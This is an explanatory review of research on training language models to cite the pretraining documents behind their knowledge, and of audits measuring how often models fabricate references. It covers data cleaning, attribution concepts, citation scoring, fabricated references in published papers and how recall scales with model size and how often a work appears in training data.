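# Training language models to cite the pretraining documents behind their knowledge

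## What does it mean for a model to cite its own training data?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Most of its factual knowledge comes from a training corpus of web pages, papers, books and code, which can contain billions of documents. A model cites its training data when it names, from memory and without a search engine, the document in that corpus that its answer came from. Ordinary models are bad at this because they aren't trained to keep track of which document each fact came from. Since about 2024, a small number of researchers have been trying to train models to do it.

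A model asked for the diameter of the Moon can reply "3,475 kilometres" without giving a source. A model connected to a search engine can give the same number with a link to a NASA page that the search step placed in its prompt. A model without search can also give the number and cite a source, such as *Fun Facts About the Moon*, but it generates both the number and the title from its weights.

The link to the NASA page is an external citation, and the title from memory is an internal one. They can look identical on the screen. For external citation, the search usually runs before the model writes, but some systems search afterwards for pages that match the finished answer. Most commercial products offer external citation, and most researchers study it. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers and counts 126 approaches that use outside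 evidence and 25 that rely on the model's memory (some papers do both). Of the 25 memory-based approaches, 72% only measure how well existing models cite, without trying to improve them.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. Parametric knowledge is what the model can later state without a document in front of it, and it is stored in the parameters, or weights, that training adjusts. Continual pretraining is further next-token training of an already pretrained model on a new or relabelled set of documents. Most citation experiments use it because pretraining from scratch costs too much. Instruction tuning then trains the model on example requests and answers, and in these experiments the answers include a citation. To be cited, a document needs a name, called a document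 identifier, which may be a title, a URL or an arbitrary number.

### Where the source gets lost

A model's knowledge does come from documents, so there is usually something to cite. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models with a fully public training corpus, on multiple-choice questions. The largest model got 80 to 83% right on material from the corpus and about 44% on events that came after it. That gap is inflated because the study dropped every question about later events that any of the models could answer in open-ended form.

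First, the training data is cleaned, a process that *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a later model in the same line, documents in detail. The developers took 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and stripped out the HTML. They deleted exact copies. They then looked for near copies, such as one article on several sites under different headers, and kept only the most recently crawled version. Finally, they cut long strings that recur across documents, many of them headers and footers. These deletions reduced the web pool from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. After more selection and the addition of papers and code, the final mix holds 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens. The surviving copy of an article may therefore be a repost, and the header with the publisher's name may be gone.

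A document's URL, author and date are normally stored in separate fields from its text, and developers leave those fields out of training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) calls this usual practice "context-free". In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) instead trained models on news articles that each open with lines giving the URL, country and continent. Their control models got the same articles without those lines, as nearly all models do. Without such information, a joke and a biography are equivalent training samples. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Tim doesn't cook anymore", a joke about Apple's Tim Cook, and a sober account of his career.

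Developers then cut the text into sequences of a fixed length, which models need for training. Filling up short documents with blanks would waste computing time, so developers join the documents end to end, with a marker between them, and split the result at equal intervals. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and a sequence length of 8. The cuts fall after tokens 8, 16 and 24 and break the three longest documents, although only the 14-token one was too long to fit. In another of the paper's examples, the name and dates of a conference land in one sequence and the venue in the next, so the model cannot learn from that text where the conference took place. Similarly, if a long document has its title at the top, the model trains on everything after the first cut without seeing the title.

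Ding and colleagues propose packing documents whole wherever they fit, so that fewer are split. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) reports that the NeMo training framework can still split documents at random unless users prepare the sequences themselves.

Packing also puts unrelated documents side by side. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a model to link facts to document identifiers. They found in early trials that packing severely hurt the model's citations. They attribute this to the model linking an identifier to facts from neighbouring documents in the same sequence, and they had to block attention across document boundaries.

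Suppose the URL somehow survived all of this. The training objective would still give the model no reason to treat it as a source. Pretraining adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximise

$$\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the tokens of a sequence. Every term rewards a good guess at the next token given the earlier ones, and no term rewards a good guess at which document the tokens belong to. If the URL is not among the tokens, it plays no part. If it stands at the top, the model gets practice at going from URL to text, which is the reverse of citing.

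Training produces one set of weights that all the documents have adjusted, with no record of sources. Ye and colleagues describe parametric knowledge as something a model reconstructs at each use, whereas a database would look it up. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of data provenance, attributes the lack of a source record partly to design, since developers do not build current models with the link from source to output in mind.

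Even ordinary models can produce references, because their training text is full of bibliographies and news stories that name their sources, and they learn to predict those strings like any others. But they learn how people write about a work this way, and the title of a famous paper could appear in thousands of reference lists in the corpus even if the paper itself was never included.

### Existence, support and cause

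In the earlier example, the model answered "3,475 kilometres" and cited *Fun Facts About the Moon*. Whether that is a good citation depends on which of three properties we mean by "good".

The cited work should exist; otherwise, the citation is fabricated. Developers can prevent fabricated citations with constrained decoding, which lets the model output only identifiers from a fixed list. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with the titles of the documents in its corpus. This method guarantees only that the cited document exists.

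The cited work should also support the claim. *Fun Facts About the Moon* is a supporting document if it gives the claimed diameter. If it is real but covers only the phases of the Moon, the reference is misattributed.

For some purposes, the cited work should also be the reason the model produces the claim. We call a training document a causal source if the model would not have produced the claim without it.

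Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, from whom the Moon question comes, have a name for each of the last two. Support is *corroborative* attribution and cause is *contributive* attribution. (Two research communities had been using the bare word "attribution", one for each, which caused about as much confusion as one would expect.)

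Corroboration is a relation between a document and a claim. Depending on the standard, the document must match the claim word for word, validly paraphrase it, or entail it, meaning that the claim follows from the document. Corroboration doesn't depend on which model made the claim, so a page written after training ended can corroborate a model's answer, and it would corroborate the same answer from any other model.

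Whether a document contributed to a claim depends on how a particular model would differ if it had been trained without that document. Write $M_D$ for the model trained on the corpus $D$, and $M_{D \setminus s}$ for a model trained on the same corpus without the document $s$. Under the answer-based definition, $s$ contributed to a claim if the answer of $M_{D \setminus s}$ no longer supports the claim. For example, *Fun Facts About the Moon* contributed if removing it changes the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if the new answer is "3,475,000 meters", which is the same length as in the claim. Nobody can retrain a large model once for each of several billion documents, so researchers estimate the effect or run the experiment on a small scale.

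Supporting an answer and causing the model to give it are separate properties of a document, and neither implies the other. Thousands of pages give the Moon's diameter, and the model would almost certainly still get it right if any one of them were deleted. Each page therefore supports the answer, but none caused it under the strict test that deleting a cause must change the answer. The answer probably has no single causal source, and the pages are jointly responsible for it. When an obscure fact occurs in only one document, that document is likely to be both the support and the causal source.

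A document can also influence an answer without containing it. Worledge and colleagues note that methods for tracing influence sometimes flag training texts unrelated to the answer's content. For example, a table for converting miles to kilometres might have let the model give a distance in kilometres.

Even when a model cites an external passage in its prompt, that passage may not have caused its answer. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested this by replacing a value in the retrieved passages with a false one and asking again. In 1.2% to 15.7% of the decidable cases, depending on the model, the model repeated the original value, which could only have come from memory. A citation that supports a claim but that the model chose after the fact is called post-rationalised, and it will always pass a check for support.

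### Scoring a citation

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual forms of citation recall and citation precision, two of the field's three main scores. Suppose a model's answer about the Moon contains five claims.

| Claim | What the model cites | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon is 3,475 km across | A fact sheet with that figure | Yes |
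| It orbits at about 384,400 km and takes 27.3 days | One page with the distance, one with the period | Yes, by both together |
| Apollo 11 landed there in July 1969 | A history of the landing, and a page about tides | Yes, by the history |
| Its surface gravity is about a sixth of Earth's | A handbook that does not exist | No |
| It has ice near its poles | Nothing | No |

*Citation recall* is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Three claims out of five pass, so recall is 60%.

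*Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their claims. The answer contains six citations. The page about tides fails because it cannot support the landing date by itself and the claim is just as well supported without it. The imaginary handbook also fails. The distance page and the period page both pass because the claim needs both, even though neither is enough alone. Four of the six citations pass, so the precision is 67%.

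Evaluating a model requires both precision and recall. A model that cited only the fact sheet and left the other four claims uncited would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. The judge is normally another language model trained to decide whether one text entails another, so its mistakes affect the scores.

Short questions often have a single designated document, and Huang and colleagues count a citation as correct only if it matches that document. A model that cites a different page with the same figure gets no credit, so such scores may understate how often the citations support the answer.

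*Hits@k* is the share of cases in which the right identifier is among the model's top *k* ranked guesses. Suppose each of the five claims has one designated document, and the model ranks those documents 1st, 3rd, 1st, 7th and 12th. Then Hits@1 is 40% (two of five) and Hits@10 is 80% (four of five). Khalifa and colleagues compute Hits@k only over questions that the model answered correctly, which matters when comparing their numbers with those from other studies.

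Precision and recall measure whether the cited documents support the answer, and Hits@k measures whether the model's top k citations include the document the experimenters picked. None of these scores measures whether a cited document caused the model to know the fact. The document the experimenters picked is certain to be the fact's source only if the fact appears nowhere else in the training data. Khalifa and colleagues ensured this by inventing biographies in which each fact belongs to one document, but a fact in ordinary web text may appear in several.

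### What people want internal citations for

The most obvious use is checking answers, for which one or two supporting documents are enough. A search engine can also supply these, but Huang and colleagues point out that search adds delay, sometimes returns bad pages and is sometimes switched off, and they want a model to have a fallback.

When a model repeats a falsehood, developers need to find out which training documents to correct or delete. Worledge and colleagues argue that this means finding documents that both support the answer and helped cause it. Deleting an influential document may not change what the answer says if the document's content is unrelated, and deleting a page that repeats the error may not remove the error if the page didn't influence the model. *DataDignity* (2026) raises the further question of whether deleting a document actually removed its effect.

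Crediting authors is more demanding. If payment depends on whose work shaped an answer, the relevant measure is the share of all contributing documents that the system names, not whether those documents support the answer. Leaving out a major contributor could have legal consequences. Worledge and colleagues call this measure attribution recall, which is easy to confuse with citation recall and much harder to achieve. Schreieder and colleagues observe that memory-based methods may manage only one citation per claim, which would be a poor basis for dividing payment among a thousand authors.

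Finally, researchers want to study whether a model is reproducing a text from its training data or combining many texts into an answer. Worledge and colleagues count a passage as memorised only if a training document matches it word for word and also strongly influenced it. A match alone isn't enough, because the passage could be a stock phrase that appears in many documents.

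## How often do references recalled from memory turn out to be real?

Researchers have mostly studied this question with scholarly references, because they can check bibliographic databases to see whether a paper exists. They tested ordinary models that had not been trained to cite their training data. Without a search engine, the worst model named a real work about 5% of the time and the best more than 80%. These rates vary partly because the models differ, and partly because the researchers asked for different things and used different methods to decide that a work did not exist.

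### The baseline from 2023

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short papers of the kind first-year college students write, on topics such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit. Each paper had to cite at least five scholarly sources. Walters and Wilder then searched by hand for all 636 cited works in Google Scholar, library catalogues, publishers' websites and elsewhere. They counted a work as real if they found a match or near-match for both its title and its authors. Before calling an article fabricated, they checked the journal issue in which it should have appeared.

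By this standard, GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. The rate fell most for journal articles, from 73% to 18%. It stayed at 70% for book chapters, although the two models cited only 33 chapters in total. The fabricated articles looked plausible because they nearly always named a real journal.

Among references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained mistakes, such as a wrong year or page number. As a result, only about 26% of all GPT-3.5's references and 62% of all GPT-4's were both real and accurate.

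### Two larger audits in 2026

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science. Each request named a representative paper and asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references related to it. Of the 331,809 references the researchers could read, 50.3% matched no existing work. This rate ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

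These headline rates combine two kinds of run. In half of the runs, Xu and colleagues switched on web search and step-by-step reasoning, and in the other half they switched both off. Only the second kind tests memory:

| Model | Released | References not found, search off |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 14.7% |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 21.4% |
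| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2 | September 2025 | 42.3% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 42.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 44.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 59.7% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | June 2025 | 75.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | April 2025 | 75.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 80.3% |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | June 2025 | 95.3% |

Search did not help. The average rate was 52.7% without it and 54.8% with it, and GPT-5 got worse with search, at 59.0%. However, Xu and colleagues used the models through a third-party service, and they warn that its search settings may not have turned on the developers' own search tools.

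*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models, most of them small or mid-sized: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Small 3. Naser asked them for at least eight papers on each of 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and told them to cite only papers they were confident existed. Naser then looked up 69,557 references in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. The share that could not be confirmed ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

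Naser reports that 74.1% of references were unconfirmed when the prompt asked for recent work and 55.0% when it asked for seminal work. The rate over all 69,557 references is 42%, which is puzzling because an average can't be lower than both of the rates it combines.

The likely explanation is a further condition, described in the appendix, in which Naser gave the models a list of candidate papers and had them pick five, so they did not have to remember any. The response counts imply 606 such requests per model, or about 3,000 references copied from the prompt. GPT-5-mini produced only 3,555 references in total. If that total includes the copied references, as seems likely, most of GPT-5-mini's references came from the supplied lists, and its rate of 11.4% is weak evidence about its memory.

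Naser also had the models explain the same topics with a prompt that explicitly told them not to cite papers or authors, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a reference. Naser concludes that fabrication is induced by prompts and is not intrinsic to the models. However, the result shows only that the models followed the instruction, not whether they would have cited anything without it.

### How a checker decides that a work does not exist

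With this many references, researchers have to check them with software. A checker splits each reference into fields such as title, authors and year, searches one or more databases for the closest entry, and scores their similarity. If the score falls below a cut-off, the checker marks the work as nonexistent.

Naser scores each reference out of 100, with up to 60 points for the words its title shares with the database entry, up to 20 for the authors and up to 20 for the year. A reference needs 80 points to count as confirmed. Xu and colleagues' checker compares only the titles, character by character, and requires a similarity above 0.9, which allows a difference of a word or two in a long title.

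One frequently miscited paper illustrates the difference. Its real title is *AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty*. Xu and colleagues found 16 published papers that call it *Augmix: A Simple Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty under Data Shift*, perhaps because the cite button on OpenReview, a website for conference reviewing, returns that title. The two titles share 10 of their 13 distinct words. If the authors and the year match, the reference scores

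$$60 \times \tfrac{10}{13} + 20 + 20 \approx 86$$

on Naser's scale and passes. It failed the check by Xu and colleagues.

To estimate the checker's error rate, Naser had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search the web for each of 225 sampled references. All 75 confirmed references were real, but 8 of the 75 that the checker had classed as hallucinated were also real, so roughly one in ten of those verdicts was wrong.

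The remaining 75 had scores between 65 and 79, which Naser calls "probable" matches, and 71 of them were real. The headline hallucination rates include every probable match, and these make up 58% of the supposed hallucinations. With the cut-off at 65, the unmatched share falls from 42% to 17% overall, ranging from 9.3% for GPT-5-mini to 23.8% for Kimi K2.5. The strict cut-off therefore makes the models look considerably worse than they are, although the supplied lists probably make their memory look better.

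Xu and colleagues checked by hand 400 model-written references that their software had rejected, and found that 392 of the rejections were correct. The software did much worse on the reference lists of published papers, where only 739 (29%) of the 2,530 references it flagged were invalid. Most of the others were real papers that turned up after a longer search, and some were websites or code repositories.

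The reason is the difference in base rates. About half of the models' references were invented, so a flag was usually correct. In the published papers, only about one reference in 3,000 was invalid, so even a very low false-alarm rate produced more false alarms than correct flags.

### Why the rates differ so much

The results can depend as much on the audit as on the model. Two models appear in both 2026 audits. For DeepSeek-V3.1, Xu and colleagues found 14.7% with search off, and Naser found 28.9% or 14.0%, depending on the cut-off. For Llama 4 Maverick, Xu and colleagues found 44.2%, and Naser found 33.5% or 11.8%.

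The requests were very different. Walters and Wilder wanted at least five sources on a broad topic and let the model pick them. Xu and colleagues asked for "realistic and credible references", demanded an exact number and forbade an empty answer, so a model that knew too few relevant papers had no permitted way to stop early. This may be why GPT-5 did worse in their audit than the much older GPT-4 did in 2023. (The length of the list seems not to be the problem, since asking for 30 references instead of 10 had no consistent effect.)

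The rate also varies by field. Across the 13 models, it averaged 28.8% for computation and language and 80.2% for digital libraries. Naser, using the strict cut-off, found rates of 26.6% for AI and 50.1% for structural engineering.

The publication date also affects how often recalled references are real. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 27.6% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. A model can't remember a paper that appeared after its training data ended, and prompting it for recent work pushes it towards those papers.

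None of these rates describes a flagship model of late 2026. The newest models that Xu and colleagues tested came out in September 2025, and Naser deliberately left out large models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus. Newer versions are also not always better. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 at both of Naser's cut-offs (56.8% against 48.8% at the strict one, and 22.8% against 19.2% at the loose one).

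### Fabricated references in published work

Many authors who use chatbots don't delete every invented reference before submitting a paper. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

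Some real references always fail such a search, so Zhao and colleagues took the share of unmatched titles before language models came into wide use as the normal error rate. They attributed the later excess to language models, without trying to identify which individual references were fabricated. The unmatched share was stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN.

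From this they estimate that 146,932 fabricated references appeared in papers in the four archives in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year. They consider this a lower bound because they allowed for misspellings and checked only titles.

The evidence that language models are responsible is fairly strong. On arXiv, manuscripts that used more words typical of AI-written text also had more unmatched references. It's less clear how many of these references came from a model's memory. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the steep rise in 2024 may be due to AI search tools and research assistants, which assemble citations from web pages.

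Another audit of PubMed Central, published by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* in 2026, found a much lower rate. According to Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, it found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% works out to nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, since the papers they sampled from the archive have about 51 references each. The two rates probably differ partly because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with an identifier such as a PubMed number, which an invented reference may well lack. The share of papers with a fabricated reference also rose steeply in Topaz and colleagues' data, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

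*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found that about one in twenty papers in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, contained at least two references that were likely hallucinations. It counted works that do not exist and real works with a substantially wrong list of authors, but ignored wrong years and venues. Some award-winning papers also contained likely hallucinations.

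Xu and colleagues searched papers from eight conferences, including these two, and found at least one invalid reference in only 1.6% of the papers from 2025. Their checker accepts a real title with invented authors, which probably accounts for some of the difference. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) counted nearly 300 affected papers from 2024 and 2025 at three language technology conferences, half of them from the most recent conference.

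Moderators and peer reviewers miss most fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still in the published versions. One reason may be that reviewers seldom look. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 did not check references thoroughly.

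Each fabricated reference that is published also makes the next one harder to catch. Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries don't match any real publication. Their check accepts a title if several papers cite it, so an invented work can pass once enough authors have copied the reference. Developers also train models on archives of these papers, so future models may learn the fabricated references as if they were real.

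### What arXiv and publishers do about it

In 2026, arXiv announced a penalty for authors who do not check what a model wrote for them. 404 Media reported that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, named hallucinated references and remarks from the model to its user as examples of "incontrovertible evidence" of such neglect. arXiv bans these authors for one year and after that accepts their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first.

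Dietterich announced the ban on the social network X, and Tay notes that he did not post it on a formal arXiv page. A Times Higher Education headline called it "welcome but unenforceable". Judging by the audits, enforcement is difficult partly because automatic checkers raise many false alarms on real papers, so someone has to confirm each case by hand. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check their 2,530 flags.

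In October 2026, arXiv went further and limited authors to two submissions a month (Gooding, 2026). The limit targets the large number of AI-written papers in general, not references in particular. Submissions had doubled in two years, according to Gault (2026), and moderators could not keep up.

Springer Nature retracted a book on machine learning after it could not verify 25 of the 46 references, Tay reports. It also retracted a journal article in which 12 of 14 references reportedly did not exist. Rules about AI use often target something other than false references. IEEE, a large engineering publisher, requires authors to disclose that they used AI, which does not ensure that anybody checks the references.

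### Real references that do not support the claim

These rates measure only fabrication. A misattributed reference passes every check described so far, because a database can confirm that a paper exists but not that it supports the sentence citing it.

The two 2026 audits, one by Naser and one by Xu and colleagues, could not have measured misattribution. They asked for lists of papers on a topic, so there were no claims for the papers to support. Walters and Wilder had the models write full papers and judged every cited work at least broadly relevant to its topic, but relevance is a much weaker test than support.

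Even a reference to a real article may lead the reader to the wrong place. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders. Among its references to real journal articles, 36% had an incorrect DOI, the permanent identifier that readers use to find an article online.

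Zhao and colleagues say misattributed references are more common than invented ones and harder to detect, although they did not measure how often misattribution occurs. If they are right, the share of references that exist overstates the share that a reader could rely on.

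## Which sources does a model remember?

A model is much more likely to recall a work correctly if other texts mention it often, and larger models recall more of the obscure works. Researchers have found this pattern in references, author lists and lists of coauthors. Nearly all of them had to estimate how often the training data mentions a work, because most developers don't publish their training data. When models write reference lists from memory, the real works they include tend to be more famous than the ones human authors choose, though it is debatable whether to call that a bias.

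### Model size and the amount written on a topic

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics formed six groups, each running from broad to narrow, for example from "political science" to "democratic elections", "voter turnout" and "biometric voter registration". The models returned 8,913 references.

Each reference received a quality score from 0 to 1, calculated by multiplying its authenticity by its relevance. For authenticity, a program called SourceVerify compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier with bibliographic databases. Matching fields raised the authenticity score and contradictory ones lowered it. For relevance, another model classified the work as on topic, partly on topic or off topic. A real paper on the wrong subject therefore scores 0, while one cited with the wrong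 year loses only part of its score.

Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other authors tested its accuracy without Smith. In 301 human ratings, the program never confirmed an invented reference. It failed to confirm 17 real ones, all of which contained some error.

Smith and colleagues then fitted a formula to 16 models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral), with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters:

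$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

$P$ is the number of parameters, apparently in billions, judging by the constants. $S$ is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. It is an estimate of how much the training data contains about that topic. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

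For a model with 8 billion parameters and a topic with a million works, the sum in brackets is 1.34 + 2.76 − 5.19 = −1.09, which gives a quality of 0.25. The same calculation for a larger model and a much smaller topic gives:

| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Making the model ten times larger adds 1.48 to the sum, but making a topic's literature ten times larger adds only 0.46. By this formula, a model one-tenth the size would need a topic with about 1,600 times as many works to do equally well.

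The formula explains 60% of the variance in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone explains 42%, and the topic adds 18 percentage points. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in training. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 on average, while Qwen3 8B, which is the same size, scored 0.05.

Smith and colleagues divide the curve into a floor, a ramp and a ceiling. Models on the floor mostly fill in a template. SourceVerify could confirm only 22 of the 215 references from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. Eight of that model's nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and the surname "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics.

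As scores rise toward the ceiling, models increasingly recall real works but often get some details wrong. The share of fully verified references was 30% for Llama 3.1 8B, 63% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 72% for the 405-billion-parameter base model. Near the ceiling, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.76 and 0.81. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.85, so the ceiling may be higher than those three models suggest.

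Larger models also recalled less famous works. The median correctly recalled work had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405B base model. This is consistent with a small model retaining only the works it has seen most often.

### Why size and frequency might matter

Smith and colleagues motivate their formula with an idea called superposition. A network meets many more facts in training than it has independent directions in which to store them, so it stores them in directions that overlap. When it retrieves one fact, it also picks up some interference from the others. Random directions in a space of $N$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the model can recall a fact if

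$$s(f) > \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $f$ is how often the fact appears in training and $s(f)$ is the strength of the resulting signal. Repetition strengthens the signal, and a larger model has more dimensions and therefore less interference.

They say explicitly that this argument motivates the formula but does not derive it. The argument relies on three power laws that they cannot test separately with their data, and they chose the S-shaped curve partly because it is convenient and stays between 0 and 1. The evidence for that shape is also weak, since a straight-line formula with the same two variables explains 57% of the variance, almost as much as the curve.

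A simpler explanation for the effect of the topic might be that some topics have far more works to choose from. OpenAlex lists 8.5 million works on health but only 32 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. A model asked about health can pick the ten works it recalls best out of millions, but on rural dropout it has to recall almost a third of the literature. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that $S$ mixes the number of facts about a topic with how often texts repeat each one.

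Smith and colleagues also use the formula to estimate how large a model would need to be to remember obscure topics well. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. They estimate that reaching 0.90 on rural dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters, although their printed constants give about 33 trillion. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the largest model used in the fit, which had 405 billion parameters. The gap between the two topics also overstates how much this model's scores depend on the size of the literature. Across all 24 topics, its scores had a correlation of only 0.02 with the number of works, compared with a median of 0.55 across the 38 models. Smith and colleagues attribute the low correlation to most of its scores being near the ceiling.

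The study is observational. Smith and colleagues could not see any model's training data or change how often a topic appeared in it. Newer models may differ in both size and data quality, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. The study also used a single prompt, in English. To show that frequency causes better recall, someone would have to train models of the same size on data that differs only in how often it mentions particular works.

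### Famous papers and famous researchers

Citation counts allow a finer test because they describe individual papers. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers from eight fields and asked who wrote them. The error rate is the share of distinct names across the true list and the model's list that appear in only one of them. If a paper has three authors and the model names two of them plus an invented one, two of the four distinct names appear in only one list, so the error rate is 50%.

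For papers with at most two citations, the error rate exceeded 98% in all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. More-cited papers had lower error rates in every field, and this remained true after Zhong and colleagues controlled for the number of authors, title length, year and field. Each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about a third.

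They also checked whether a paper's citation count is a reasonable estimate of how often it is mentioned in training data. In two open training corpora, they counted the documents that contain both a paper's title and its first author's name. Papers with up to four citations hardly appeared, and papers with more citations generally appeared in more documents. This supports using citations to estimate how often individual papers are mentioned, but it does not test the topic counts that Smith and colleagues used.

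A model that can't recall a paper's authors may still know something about them. Zhong and colleagues turned the questions into multiple choice, with the true author list and three others from the same field. Even for papers with at most two citations, GPT-4o scored 79% after a correction for guessing. Its accuracy fell when the wrong options included a real collaborator of the first author, but stayed far above chance. The model may sometimes have recognised who works on a subject without remembering the paper itself. In the original questions, the models had no option to say that they didn't know, so the error rates apply when a model has to answer.

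A smaller study, *LLM-Metrics* (Shen, Zhao and Zhu, 2026), found a much weaker link between how well models remember a paper and how often it is cited. It gave 17 models multiple-choice questions about 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. The correlation with citation counts from May 2026 was only 0.15, and it did not rise steadily with model size. This is weak evidence against the role of frequency, because many of the citations came after the models' training had ended and couldn't have affected what the models saw. The study's template for title questions also contains the title that the model is supposed to identify.

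The same inequality shows up in what models recall about people. Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, asked three models to name the coauthors of 1,596 researchers from ten disciplines and eight world regions. Half of the researchers came from the most cited quarter of their group and half from the least cited. Measured against OpenAlex, the scores for recovering coauthors were:

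| Model | Highly cited researchers | Less cited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.49 | 0.32 |

These scores are generous because Kalhor and Mashhadi compared only surnames and accepted a spelling similarity of 0.6, barely above the 0.5 or so they give for random similarity. With a stricter cut-off of 0.9, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.33 for highly cited researchers and 0.10 for the others. The absolute scores are therefore unreliable, but the gap between the two groups does not depend on loose matching.

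The differences between fields and regions are harder to interpret. DeepSeek R1 and Mixtral did significantly better on highly cited researchers in every discipline and region when measured against OpenAlex. Against Google Scholar, which lists far fewer coauthors, the gap was no longer clearly significant for DeepSeek R1 in clinical medicine and Sub-Saharan Africa, or for Mixtral in North Africa. Kalhor and Mashhadi suggest that the training data may represent researchers in that field and those regions more evenly. But a small gap could also mean that the model remembers even the highly cited researchers badly, and the lack of a significant difference in one database is not evidence that the model remembers highly cited and less cited researchers equally well.

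Zhong and colleagues found more consistent differences between fields. All three of their models made the most errors on materials science and chemistry and the fewest on computer science and physics.

### How models' reference lists differ from human ones

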